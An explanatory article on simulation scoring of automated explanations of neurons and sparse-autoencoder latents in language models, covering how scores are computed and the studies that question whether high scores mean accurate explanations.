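# Simulation scoring of automated neuron explanations, and whether it can be trusted

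## How is an explanation of a neuron written and scored by simulation?

Simulation scoring is a method for grading short written explanations of the units inside a neural network. One language model writes a phrase describing the text to which a unit responds. A second language model, given only that phrase, predicts the unit's response to every word of other texts. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers now use simulation scoring, along with scores derived from it that need less compute, mainly on the units of sparse autoencoders, to choose between explanations and to compare autoencoders.

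### Neurons and activations

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. It updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP block begins by computing several thousand numbers from the vector, all by the same recipe:

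$$a_i = \phi(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and $\phi$ is a fixed function that maps most negative values to roughly zero. Each $i$ is one neuron, and $a_i$ is its activation at that token. A neuron "fires" where its activation is high. The block then multiplies each activation by that neuron's output vector and adds the results to the token's vector, so the firing affects later layers and eventually the model's prediction of the next token.

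Training does not assign meanings to neurons, so a researcher traditionally reads texts on which a neuron fires strongly and guesses at the pattern. This is slow because models have so many neurons. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, count 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, with 6,400 in each of 48 layers. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need 25,600 hours, or about thirteen years of full-time work, and GPT-2 XL is small by present standards.

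### Writing the explanation

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the explainer, which guessed explanations for neurons in the subject model, GPT-2 XL. According to Lee and colleagues, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from GPT-2 XL's training data through the subject model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they then put the five excerpts containing its highest activations in the explainer's prompt, with one token per line and the activation beside it.

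According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), the pipeline prepares a neuron's activations for the prompt by setting negative values to zero, scaling the rest linearly to a range of 0 to 10 and rounding to whole numbers. The explainer therefore receives the pattern of the neuron's firing but not its absolute size. If the neuron fires on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, the prompt singles out the tokens with non-zero values, which would otherwise be hard to spot among long runs of zeros.

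GPT-4 explains a neuron with a short phrase, such as "days of the week", "color-related words" or "years, specifically four-digit years". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) later examined these three explanations, among others.

### Simulating the neuron and computing the score

An explanation like "color-related words" may sound right but be wrong, so the pipeline tests it. A simulator, also GPT-4 in the original work, receives the explanation and a new excerpt with no activations marked, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10. A good explanation should let a reader who knows nothing else about the neuron predict where it fires.

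The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two series of numbers. Writing $a_t$ for the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ for their averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that OpenAI's released code computes the sums over all tokens of all scoring texts pooled together. A score of 1 means the simulated values rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, 0 means there is no linear relation, and a negative score means the simulator tended to predict firing where the neuron fired little.

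Take an invented neuron with the explanation "colour words" and a scoring text of five tokens:

| | the | pale | red | climbing | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The simulator was nearly right on "red", predicted a little activity on "pale" where there was none, and missed the weak firing on "rose" because it took the word for a flower. Both series average 2. The numerator is 52 and the two sums of squares are 48 and 62, so the score is $52/\sqrt{48 \times 62}$, or about 0.95. The score is high even though the simulator missed half of the neuron's firings, because the correlation depends mostly on the tokens furthest from the average. A simulator that predicted 10 on "red" and 0 everywhere else would score slightly higher, at 0.97. One that predicted only the weak firing on "rose" would score exactly 0.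 In a longer text, the average is closer to zero and missing a weak firing lowers the score somewhat more, but the score still depends mostly on the peaks.

The absolute size of the simulated values doesn't affect the score either. Chen gives the general rule that multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the correlation unchanged. Predictions of 0, 10, 90, 0 and 0 would also have scored 0.95.

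The choice of scoring texts matters as much as the formula. Most neurons are quiet on most text, so a few random excerpts may contain no strong activations, leaving little for an explanation to predict. OpenAI's usual remedy was the top-and-random set, which Huang and colleagues describe as ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five drawn at random. At 64 tokens each, that makes 640 tokens per neuron. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues copied this design in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They granted that random excerpts alone would be preferable with a large enough sample, but argued that a random sample of 640 tokens would miss the strong activations of all but the most frequently active units. They also scored on random excerpts only and got significantly lower scores, as Bills and colleagues had before them, so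 a simulation score means little without knowing which kind of set produced it.

The OpenAI team scored explanations by correlation but regarded ablation scoring as more authoritative. Ablation scoring feeds the simulated activations back into the subject model and measures the change in its output. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the method, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that ablation scoring took too much computation for routine use and that the team found correlation a reasonable proxy.

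### The results of 2023

OpenAI published an explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. It reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which means that, according to GPT-4, they account for most of the neuron's strongest firing. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. Either figure is well under one per cent of the neurons, and OpenAI said that most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and scores fell further in deeper layers. Lee and colleagues later sampled neurons evenly from all layers and had GPT-4 explain them with the original prompt. They found an average score of about 0.12 with a smaller model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, as the simulator.

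Explanations written by people scored better than GPT-4's, so part of the shortfall lay with the explainer, though Cunningham and colleagues read the results as showing that GPT-4 came very close to the average human. A low score can also arise because the simulator misapplies a sound explanation or because the neuron has no short description to find, and the score alone is not enough to tell which of these is the cause. When the OpenAI team varied each model in turn, larger explainers raised scores slowly, while larger subject models lowered them steeply. Larger simulators simulated better but did not reach human performance. OpenAI also raised scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its explanation using the neuron's activations on them, and by training subject models with different activation functions.

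When GPT-4 is both explainer and simulator, the two copies might share a private code or a misunderstanding, so that a phrase that means little to a human reader still lets the simulator make good predictions. Bills and colleagues therefore asked human contractors to evaluate explanations, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. That is decent evidence against a private code, but weaker evidence that any particular high-scoring explanation is accurate, since the better of two explanations can still be wrong. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models as the explainer and the simulator because of the same worry.

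OpenAI acknowledged several limitations of the method. The explanations were short, but a neuron might be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, or might track a single concept that people have no word for. The explanations described a neuron's firing as a function of the text, and did not cover the mechanism that produces the firing or its effects later in the network. Such an explanation records a correlation, and OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring one could do very poorly on texts unlike those it came from. The procedure also required a lot of compute.

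### From neurons to latents

The scoring formula works for any quantity that has one value per token, not only a neuron's activation. Bills and colleagues already applied it to directions in layer 10, which are weighted combinations of the layer's neurons. They adjusted a direction to raise its correlation with the simulator's fixed predictions, then wrote a new explanation and repeated the two steps. Atkinson and Feucht recount that the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because this process selected directions for their scores, the average does not measure how explainable the layer is as a whole, but it did suggest that single neurons might be the wrong things to explain.

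Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for better units without using the score. An SAE is a small network that takes in the activation vector $x$ of one layer of the subject model and tries to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the version used by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, work from the AI company Anthropic, the SAE first computes

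$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

and then rebuilds the input as

$$\hat x = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_e$, $b_e$, $b_d$ and the directions $d_i$ are learned. Each $i$ indexes one latent, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation at the token in question (many papers call latents "features"). Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and researchers hope that a latent active on few tokens will respond to one thing. There are usually many more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* describes one with 16 million. At five minutes each, those 16 million would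 take one person working full time well over six centuries.

Cunningham and colleagues used the OpenAI pipeline almost unchanged. They had GPT-4 explain latents from five top excerpts, and had GPT-3.5 simulate them on five other top excerpts and five random ones. They had to change the simulator because the protocol needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to its possible answers, and OpenAI's public API did not provide these for GPT-4. On Pythia-70M, a small open language model, latents scored well above neurons and random directions in the early layers, but this advantage shrank to almost nothing in the last layer. Scores also varied between individual latents. Among the first five latents in one layer, the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject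 or object" scored −0.11.

An explanation can lose marks by leaving out tokens that activate the latent. The summer 2023 post *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, from the same line of work, describes a latent that GPT-4 explained as the dollar sign in financial data. The explanation scored 0.38. In one top excerpt, the latent's activation was 4.9 on "$", 5.5 on "£" and 3.7 on "€", and a simulator working from "dollar sign" had no reason to predict the activations on "£" and "€".

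The method is still in use. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) applied it to 1,000 latents from each SAE in a series, with Google's Gemini Flash as both explainer and simulator. As a baseline, it included an SAE with random, untrained weights, whose latents scored markedly worse but still clearly above zero on average. Zero is therefore not a safe baseline for judging a score, at least in that set-up, where the simulator worked on the same texts the explainer had seen. *NeuronScope* (2026) still grades explanations of neurons by the same correlation, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) prompts its simulator for numbers from 0 to 10 for SAE latents, much as OpenAI did for neurons. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units and their explanations, offers a version of OpenAI's explainer adapted to newer models.

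### Detection and fuzzing

Researchers looked for other scores partly because simulation is slow and expensive. The simulator has to produce a number for every token. In timings that Zhang and Wang reproduce, simulating five examples took 73.9 seconds, while the methods described next took 4.3 seconds. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with its own pipeline and an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

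Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), who built that pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had a second reason. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so they argued that most of what there is to know about its activations is whether it fires at all, and that an explanation should work as a classifier, separating texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a whole text and judges whether the text activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the explanation. Fuzzing is closer to simulation, since it tests where in the text the latent fires. Detection depends less on identifying the exact token and more on describing the context. An explanation that names the right word but ignores the contexts in which that word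 activates the latent can therefore do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the word is common.

Both tests yield yes-or-no answers, which researchers often summarise as balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of positives answered yes} + \text{share of negatives answered no}\big)$$

Positives are items that activate the unit, and negatives are items that do not. Answering "yes" to everything or guessing at random gives a detection score of 0.5, so 0.6 is a weak result for detection but a fairly strong one for simulation. The two kinds of score agree only in part, as Zhang and Wang cite a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the combined detection and fuzzing scores.

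### Firing, effects and mechanism

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test a claim about when a unit fires. People who ask what a neuron "does" or "computes" often want to know more, such as what its firing causes in the rest of the model or how earlier layers make it fire.

Neurons that fire on the same text can have different effects on the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" would be correct for either neuron and would earn the same simulation score, but someone who wanted to alter the model's behaviour would need to know which of the two they had. Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between information that a unit encodes and information that the model uses. Bricken and colleagues say that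 a good decomposition of a layer should let people interpret both when each latent is active and what its downstream effects are, and that the two interpretations should be consistent.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the model's activations mainly lowered the model's prediction of a following "s", as one would expect of a latent that helps to complete "let's" and possessives. They measured this effect in a separate experiment, and the latent's score does not include it.

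To find what causes a last-layer latent involved in predicting closing brackets to activate, researchers took 20 contexts in which it reached at least half its maximum activation. They removed the previous layer's latents one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal lowered the bracket latent's activation. They repeated this layer by layer to build a tree of causes, in which they expected earlier latents to detect the various things that come before a closing bracket, such as dates and acronyms. This kind of causal explanation can be used to predict how the latent should behave on new text, whereas a phrase fitted to a few top-activating excerpts has to be tested on such text.

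## Does a high score mean the explanation is right about when the neuron fires?

An explanation can be too broad, predicting that the neuron fires on text where it doesn't, or too narrow, missing text where it does. For a neuron that fires only on apples, "fruit" is too broad and "green apples" is too narrow. Many explanations make both errors. A simulation score of 0.8 or 0.9 would seem to rule out large errors of either kind. To check this, Huang and colleagues tested the best-scoring explanations from OpenAI's pipeline on new sentences.

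### A direct test of the best explanations

Under Huang and colleagues' strict reading, an explanation is true only if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string the explanation describes and on no other string. "Days of the week" describes "Monday", "Tuesday" and infinitely many other strings, since there are endless ways to refer to each day, so they approximated the set with a short list. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and built two sets of test sentences for each neuron.

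The first set tested for false predictions, where a word fits the explanation but the neuron doesn't fire on it. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. The second set tested for missed firing, where the neuron fires on a token that doesn't fit the explanation. The researchers searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each token fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. GPT-3.5 was least reliable on explanations about spelling, because a language model has no direct access to the letters inside a token. The researchers used a simple program for those explanations instead. They dropped sentences where the explanation was too ambiguous to tell whether a word fit.

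Two numbers summarise the result for each neuron:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{described items on which the neuron fires}}{\text{all described items}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{described items on which the neuron fires}}{\text{all items on which the neuron fires}}$$

False predictions of firing lower precision, and missed firings lower recall. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

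The average precision was 0.64, the average recall 0.50 and the average F1 score 0.56. Neurons paired with random explanations had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information. But on average, a neuron in this top group did not fire on over a third of the words its explanation described, and half of the test items on which it fired fell outside the explanation. Within the group, the F1 score correlated at −0.1 with the simulation score, so an explanation with a simulation score of 0.95 was no more likely to do well on this test than one with 0.8. A second test in the same paper, on whether the neurons affect the model's output, had worse results.

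The neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in "I have a music class every Wednesday evening", but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and the days it did not fire on had no "on" before them. GPT-4's explanation had apparently left out the role of the preposition. The neuron explained as "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

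Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron activated about as strongly on words for large changes as on words for small ones. It seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small, so the explanation describes half of its behaviour and wrongly implies that it doesn't fire on large changes. Among 100 explanations with missed firings, the researchers found at least six in which the neuron fired on antonyms. In most of the other cases, the neuron fired on text that was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent group of its own, as expected if the neuron were polysemantic.

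### Why the score misses these errors

Huang and colleagues show with a small calculation how a poor explanation can earn a perfect score. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong. In the top-and-random set, the five top texts all contain "2000". A simulator that follows the explanation gets every "2000" right, so only a random text containing "2001" can reveal the error. If a share $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random texts does is

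$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For $p = 0.1\%$ this is about 0.5%, so the explanation would get a perfect score in 199 cases out of 200. Huang and colleagues' test would catch the error at once, because about half of the sentences generated from the explanation would contain "2001".

The calculation assumes that "2001" never appears in the top texts. In practice, a text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001, so scoring would expose the error somewhat more often. But one false prediction lowers the score only slightly. Suppose that the 640 scoring tokens include "2000" five times and "2001" once, and that the simulator predicts 10 on all six and 0 elsewhere, while the neuron's real activation is 10 on the five and 0 elsewhere. The score is still 0.91, and it would take three false predictions to bring it below 0.8. Adding random texts also exposes the error slowly. With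 $p = 0.1\%$, it takes about 700 random texts to have an even chance of seeing at least one "2001", and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

The contribution notes by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI credit Leo Gao, one of the team, with first noticing that explanations were overly broad and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI uses a similar case to explain why simulation scoring favours broad explanations. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the explanation "stop" can predict firing on every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because the strongest examples all contain the word and few of the random texts contain it in another context.

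### Objections to the test

One objection is that Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, however weak. The simulation score depends mostly on strong firing, and OpenAI claimed only that its best explanations account for strong firing. A neuron might fire strongly on days of the week and weakly on hundreds of other words. An explanation that mentioned only days of the week would then deserve a high simulation score but get a low recall.

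This could account for part of the low recall, but not for the precision of 0.64. A stricter threshold for firing can only reduce the number of described words on which a neuron fires, so counting faint activations as firing makes precision look better. A variant of the test provides some evidence on recall. The researchers fitted a linear rule to each neuron's activation, which amounts to choosing the cut-off that best separates described words from the rest. If the extra firing were mostly faint, a higher cut-off would remove it and the F1 score would rise sharply. The score rose only from 0.56 to 0.60, even though the same fitting raised the score of random explanations from 0 to 0.29. The neuron that responded to large and small changes alike also shows that a neuron can fire as strongly on words outside its explanation as on words the explanation covers.

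The correlation of −0.1 is weaker evidence than it looks. All 300 neurons that Huang and colleagues tested had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a relation that is clear over the whole range of scores can disappear in such a narrow band. With 300 neurons, −0.1 is also barely distinguishable from zero. The result is a good reason not to prefer an explanation scoring 0.95 to one scoring 0.85, but it doesn't show whether explanations scoring 0.9 are more accurate than those scoring 0.2.

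The test sentences are also unlike ordinary text. GPT-3.5's list gives "magenta" the same weight as "green", although people write "green" far more often, so the precision figure doesn't show how often the explanation would be wrong on a web page. Recall depends partly on how many sentences of each kind the researchers included, because adding more examples of the neuron firing on text the explanation doesn't cover lowers it. The figures of 0.64 and 0.50 therefore depend on the test's design, but the finding that many explanations with near-perfect scores make frequent errors in both directions doesn't depend on the exact figures.

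### How the choice of texts shapes the explanation

The scoring texts can hide an error, but the error often starts in the texts the explainer is given. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading top-activating texts can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns a sentence into vectors. The researchers took the final-layer vector that represents the whole sentence, treated each of its 768 entries as a neuron, and looked at the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and a sample of online novels.

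On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and written a confident explanation that had nothing in common with the other two. Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

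They also had people look for patterns in the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 entries. Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top set or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. A pattern in the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a unit stands for one thing, since the annotators found one about as often for random directions as for neurons.

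Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, distinct enough that a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. Second, nearby sentences within a region resemble each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a topic. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. Some annotators reported about one pattern for every two directions they looked at, while another reported 1.6 per direction. The patterns were not all illusory, since for some neurons the frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily with the activation in all four collections.

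Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with whole sentences, human annotators and a different kind of model, and their study predates simulation scoring. GPT-2's training data is also far more varied than a set of Quora questions, so the illusion should be milder in OpenAI's pipeline. But scoring on new texts from the same source does little to protect against it. An explanation of neuron 221 as "questions about songs" could predict the neuron's activations well on new Quora questions but fail completely on novels. The researchers recommend testing explanations on several datasets.

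Even within one corpus, an explanation's score depends on which examples are used to write it and to score it. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations of latents written from top activations alone tend to be concise and specific but fail to describe the weaker activations. Explanations written from examples sampled evenly across all activation levels cover more of the latent's behaviour, but can become too broad to mean much. In EleutherAI's experiments with GPT-2 latents, explanations based on the whole range got higher detection and fuzzing scores than those based only on top examples, when the scoring examples also came from the whole range. Scoring on a top-and-random set would reverse much of this advantage, because its strong examples all come from the top.

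### Would representative texts fix the score?

The calculation with "2000 and 2001" suggests that the problem is the scoring texts, not correlation itself. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by comparing how well 18 scoring methods detect when a correct explanation has been made too narrow or too broad.

The researchers began with labels showing which inputs contain the concept a neuron responds to, then corrupted them in two ways. The missing labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds as many false positive labels as there were true ones, scattered at random over the other inputs, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. Any sound score should fall in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over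 90% of neurons in every version of both tests. The researchers ran the tests on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

Another experiment used neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. The researchers paired each neuron with many candidate explanations and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairings above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

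| Metric | Drops when too narrow (real / simulated neurons) | Drops when too broad (real / simulated neurons) | Ranking of correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, representative inputs | 99.4% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% / 100% | 60.3% / 43.6% | 0.66 |
| F1 score | 93.7% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% / 100% | 53.7% / 60.0% | 0.80 |
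| Recall | 98.7% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.67 |

On representative inputs, correlation passes both tests and ranks explanations better than any other metric. On top-and-random inputs it fails, mainly because the score often doesn't drop when an explanation becomes too broad. Only four of the other metrics pass: the F1 score, intersection over union, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

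The arithmetic behind the difference is simple. When a neuron is either on or off and is rarely on, the correlation over the whole dataset is approximately

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

Doubling the labels cuts precision from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.71. Deleting half of them cuts recall instead, with the same effect on the correlation. The top-and-random version in this experiment used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. If one input in a thousand contains the concept, the extra labels will affect one of the 25 random inputs in about one sample in forty. Otherwise the score doesn't change, just as the score for "2000 and 2001" doesn't change unless "2001" appears. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why explanations with very high top-and-random scores did poorly in Huang and colleagues' test. It explains the false predictions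 well, but the missed firings have a different cause, which is that a scoring set with five top excerpts includes very little of a neuron's weaker firing.

The failure of balanced accuracy also affects detection and fuzzing scores. If a concept appears in one text in a thousand, an explanation that matches all of those texts and an equal number of others is wrong about only 0.1% of negative texts, and its balanced accuracy drops from 1 to 0.9995. A yes-or-no test with random negatives is therefore about as bad at detecting overly broad explanations as a top-and-random correlation.

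Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a minimum requirement, so a metric that passes could still be unreliable for other reasons. The label tests start from true labels and so leave out the simulator, whose mistakes affect a real score. They also cannot show whether a good score requires reading the explanation at all. The researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories instead of random corruption and got essentially the same results. The ranking experiment partly supports the usual practice. A top-and-random correlation ranks correct explanations far above chance, so it can separate a roughly right explanation from an unrelated one, even if it can't tell a precise explanation from a loose one.

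Using representative texts is difficult. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, studied the problem for image models, with people as the judges. Researchers in that field usually show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits. This measures only recall, and only for the strongest firing, so "animal" would get full marks for a neuron that fires only on dogs. The team wanted to measure the correlation over all images instead, but having three people label every image would cost about $600 for each explanation of each neuron. A small random sample often contains no image of the concept, so the correlation can't be estimated.

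Their solution was importance sampling. The researchers pick informative inputs more often than chance would, then give each one less weight to make up for it. If $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing input $x$ at random and $q(x)$ the probability of drawing it under the new scheme, then for any quantity $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

A top-and-random set also favours informative inputs, but the standard score doesn't apply the correcting weight $p/q$. With the correction, the researchers matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth of the labels. The best version chose images by combining the neuron's activation with a lightweight model's guess about whether the concept was present. Using activation alone still beat uniform sampling, but by less. This makes sense, because images that fit the explanation but don't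 activate the neuron show that it is too broad, and selecting by activation alone doesn't favour them.

Importance sampling does not correct the judge's errors. Human raters in the study were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept that appears in one image out of a thousand, that would mean roughly 130 false sightings for every true one. The researchers reduced this problem by combining several ratings statistically. A language model acting as a simulator has the same problem on ordinary text. If it wrongly predicts firing on one token in a hundred, its false alarms will outnumber the real activations of a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand. Some of the drop in scores that OpenAI and others observed on purely random excerpts may come from the simulator's mistakes and not from bad explanations.

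### The same question for latents

Sparse autoencoders may have made the problem smaller. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested latents on generated text, as Huang and colleagues had done for neurons, but without using explanations. They showed a language model 15 short texts that activate a latent, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and measured the share that activated it, which they call the latent's sensitivity. A latent with low sensitivity fires on an apparently arbitrary subset of the texts that fit its pattern, so even an accurate description of its examples will predict firing on texts that don't activate it.

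In an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Only 82 of these, or 6%, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The correlation between interpretability score and sensitivity was 0.24. To check that the generated texts were fair tests, people compared texts that had failed to activate a latent with its real examples. They rated 79% of these texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent.

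These figures are much more favourable than Huang and colleagues' results, but the two studies measure different things. Tian and colleagues tested whether latents respond consistently to texts like their own examples. An explanation can describe those examples badly even if the latents respond consistently. They also excluded latents that fire rarely or that often stop firing when the surrounding text is cut short, which removed about four-fifths of their sample and probably left the simpler ones. There are also signs that the latents' consistency overstates how accurate the explanations are. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the generated texts less likely to activate the latent. The researchers suspect that some descriptions were too general and imprecise. Similarly, when EleutherAI asked a model to write sentences from explanations alone, a significant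 fraction of the explanations produced no sentence that activated the latent.

Some researchers now look for texts that are likely to expose errors, rather than relying only on random samples. EleutherAI proposed taking negative examples from latents with similar output directions. For a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't", a similar latent might supply other uses of "stop", which a random sample would seldom include. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores explanations on up to 50 such negatives per latent, along with random ones and activating examples from every quarter of the activation range. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) has a language model try to refute each explanation. The model writes texts that contain no reasoning but might activate a supposed "reasoning" latent, and rewords texts that did activate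 it to see whether it stops firing.

### Vague wording

All of these tests require an explanation with a definite meaning, and many explanations don't have one. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in over 30% of OpenAI's explanations. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food, or only the ingredients of pizza, or both. Other explanations commonly name a general class and then a part of it, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This might mean that the neuron doesn't fire on question marks, or only that it fires less on them. Even "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include the end years. The pipeline gives a reader no way to get clarification from the explainer.

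Whoever runs a test has to decide what the explanation means, and the result depends on that decision. Suppose a neuron fires only on full stops, and its explanation is about sentence-ending punctuation. If the tester takes that to mean only full stops, the explanation's precision is 1. If they include question marks and exclamation marks, and the test has equal numbers of all three, its precision is one third. Huang and colleagues left out ambiguous sentences, which avoided penalising explanations for doubtful cases, but we can learn little from their figures about the words a reader would be least sure of.

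When an explanation is ambiguous, the simulator chooses how to read it, and that choice barely affects the score. Suppose a neuron fires on full stops but not on question marks, and the scoring texts contain 30 full stops and two question marks among 640 tokens. If the simulator predicts 10 on both, the score is 0.97. If it hedges with 5 on the question marks, the score is 0.99. The ambiguity lowers the score by at most 0.03 because full stops are so much more common. Most of the texts that could count against a vague explanation therefore do little to lower its score, provided it includes the right strong examples, but a reader learns less from it than from a precise one.

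Vague explanations are still a problem in newer pipelines. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter explanations of latents, and prompts it to be conservative about vague ones such as "things", "important words" and "context words". Huang and colleagues suggest the more drastic remedy of writing explanations in a restricted form of English or in a formal language such as a programming language. A rule in code would specify exactly which strings it covers, so a test could show that it was wrong. But people would need training to read such explanations, and natural language is appealing partly because it requires none.

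## Can a good score be reached without reading the explanation?

A score tests an explanation only if a scorer has to read the explanation to do well. The way a pipeline selects, crops and marks its test texts can reveal the answers, and a high score is then weak evidence that the explanation is good. Chen looked for such cues in public scoring data by writing rules that predict activations, or answer fuzzing questions, purely from how the test was built, such as where a token sits in its excerpt or how many tokens are marked. The rules use neither the explanation nor the words of the text, yet several outscored language models that were given both.

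Researchers have run similar checks on other benchmarks. For example, some benchmarks ask a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers have trained models on only one of the two sentences. If such a model still does well, the benchmark contains a shortcut. Bills and colleagues also had a baseline without explanations, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as a table of the neuron's average activation on each token. Unlike Chen's rules, the table depends on the words of the text.

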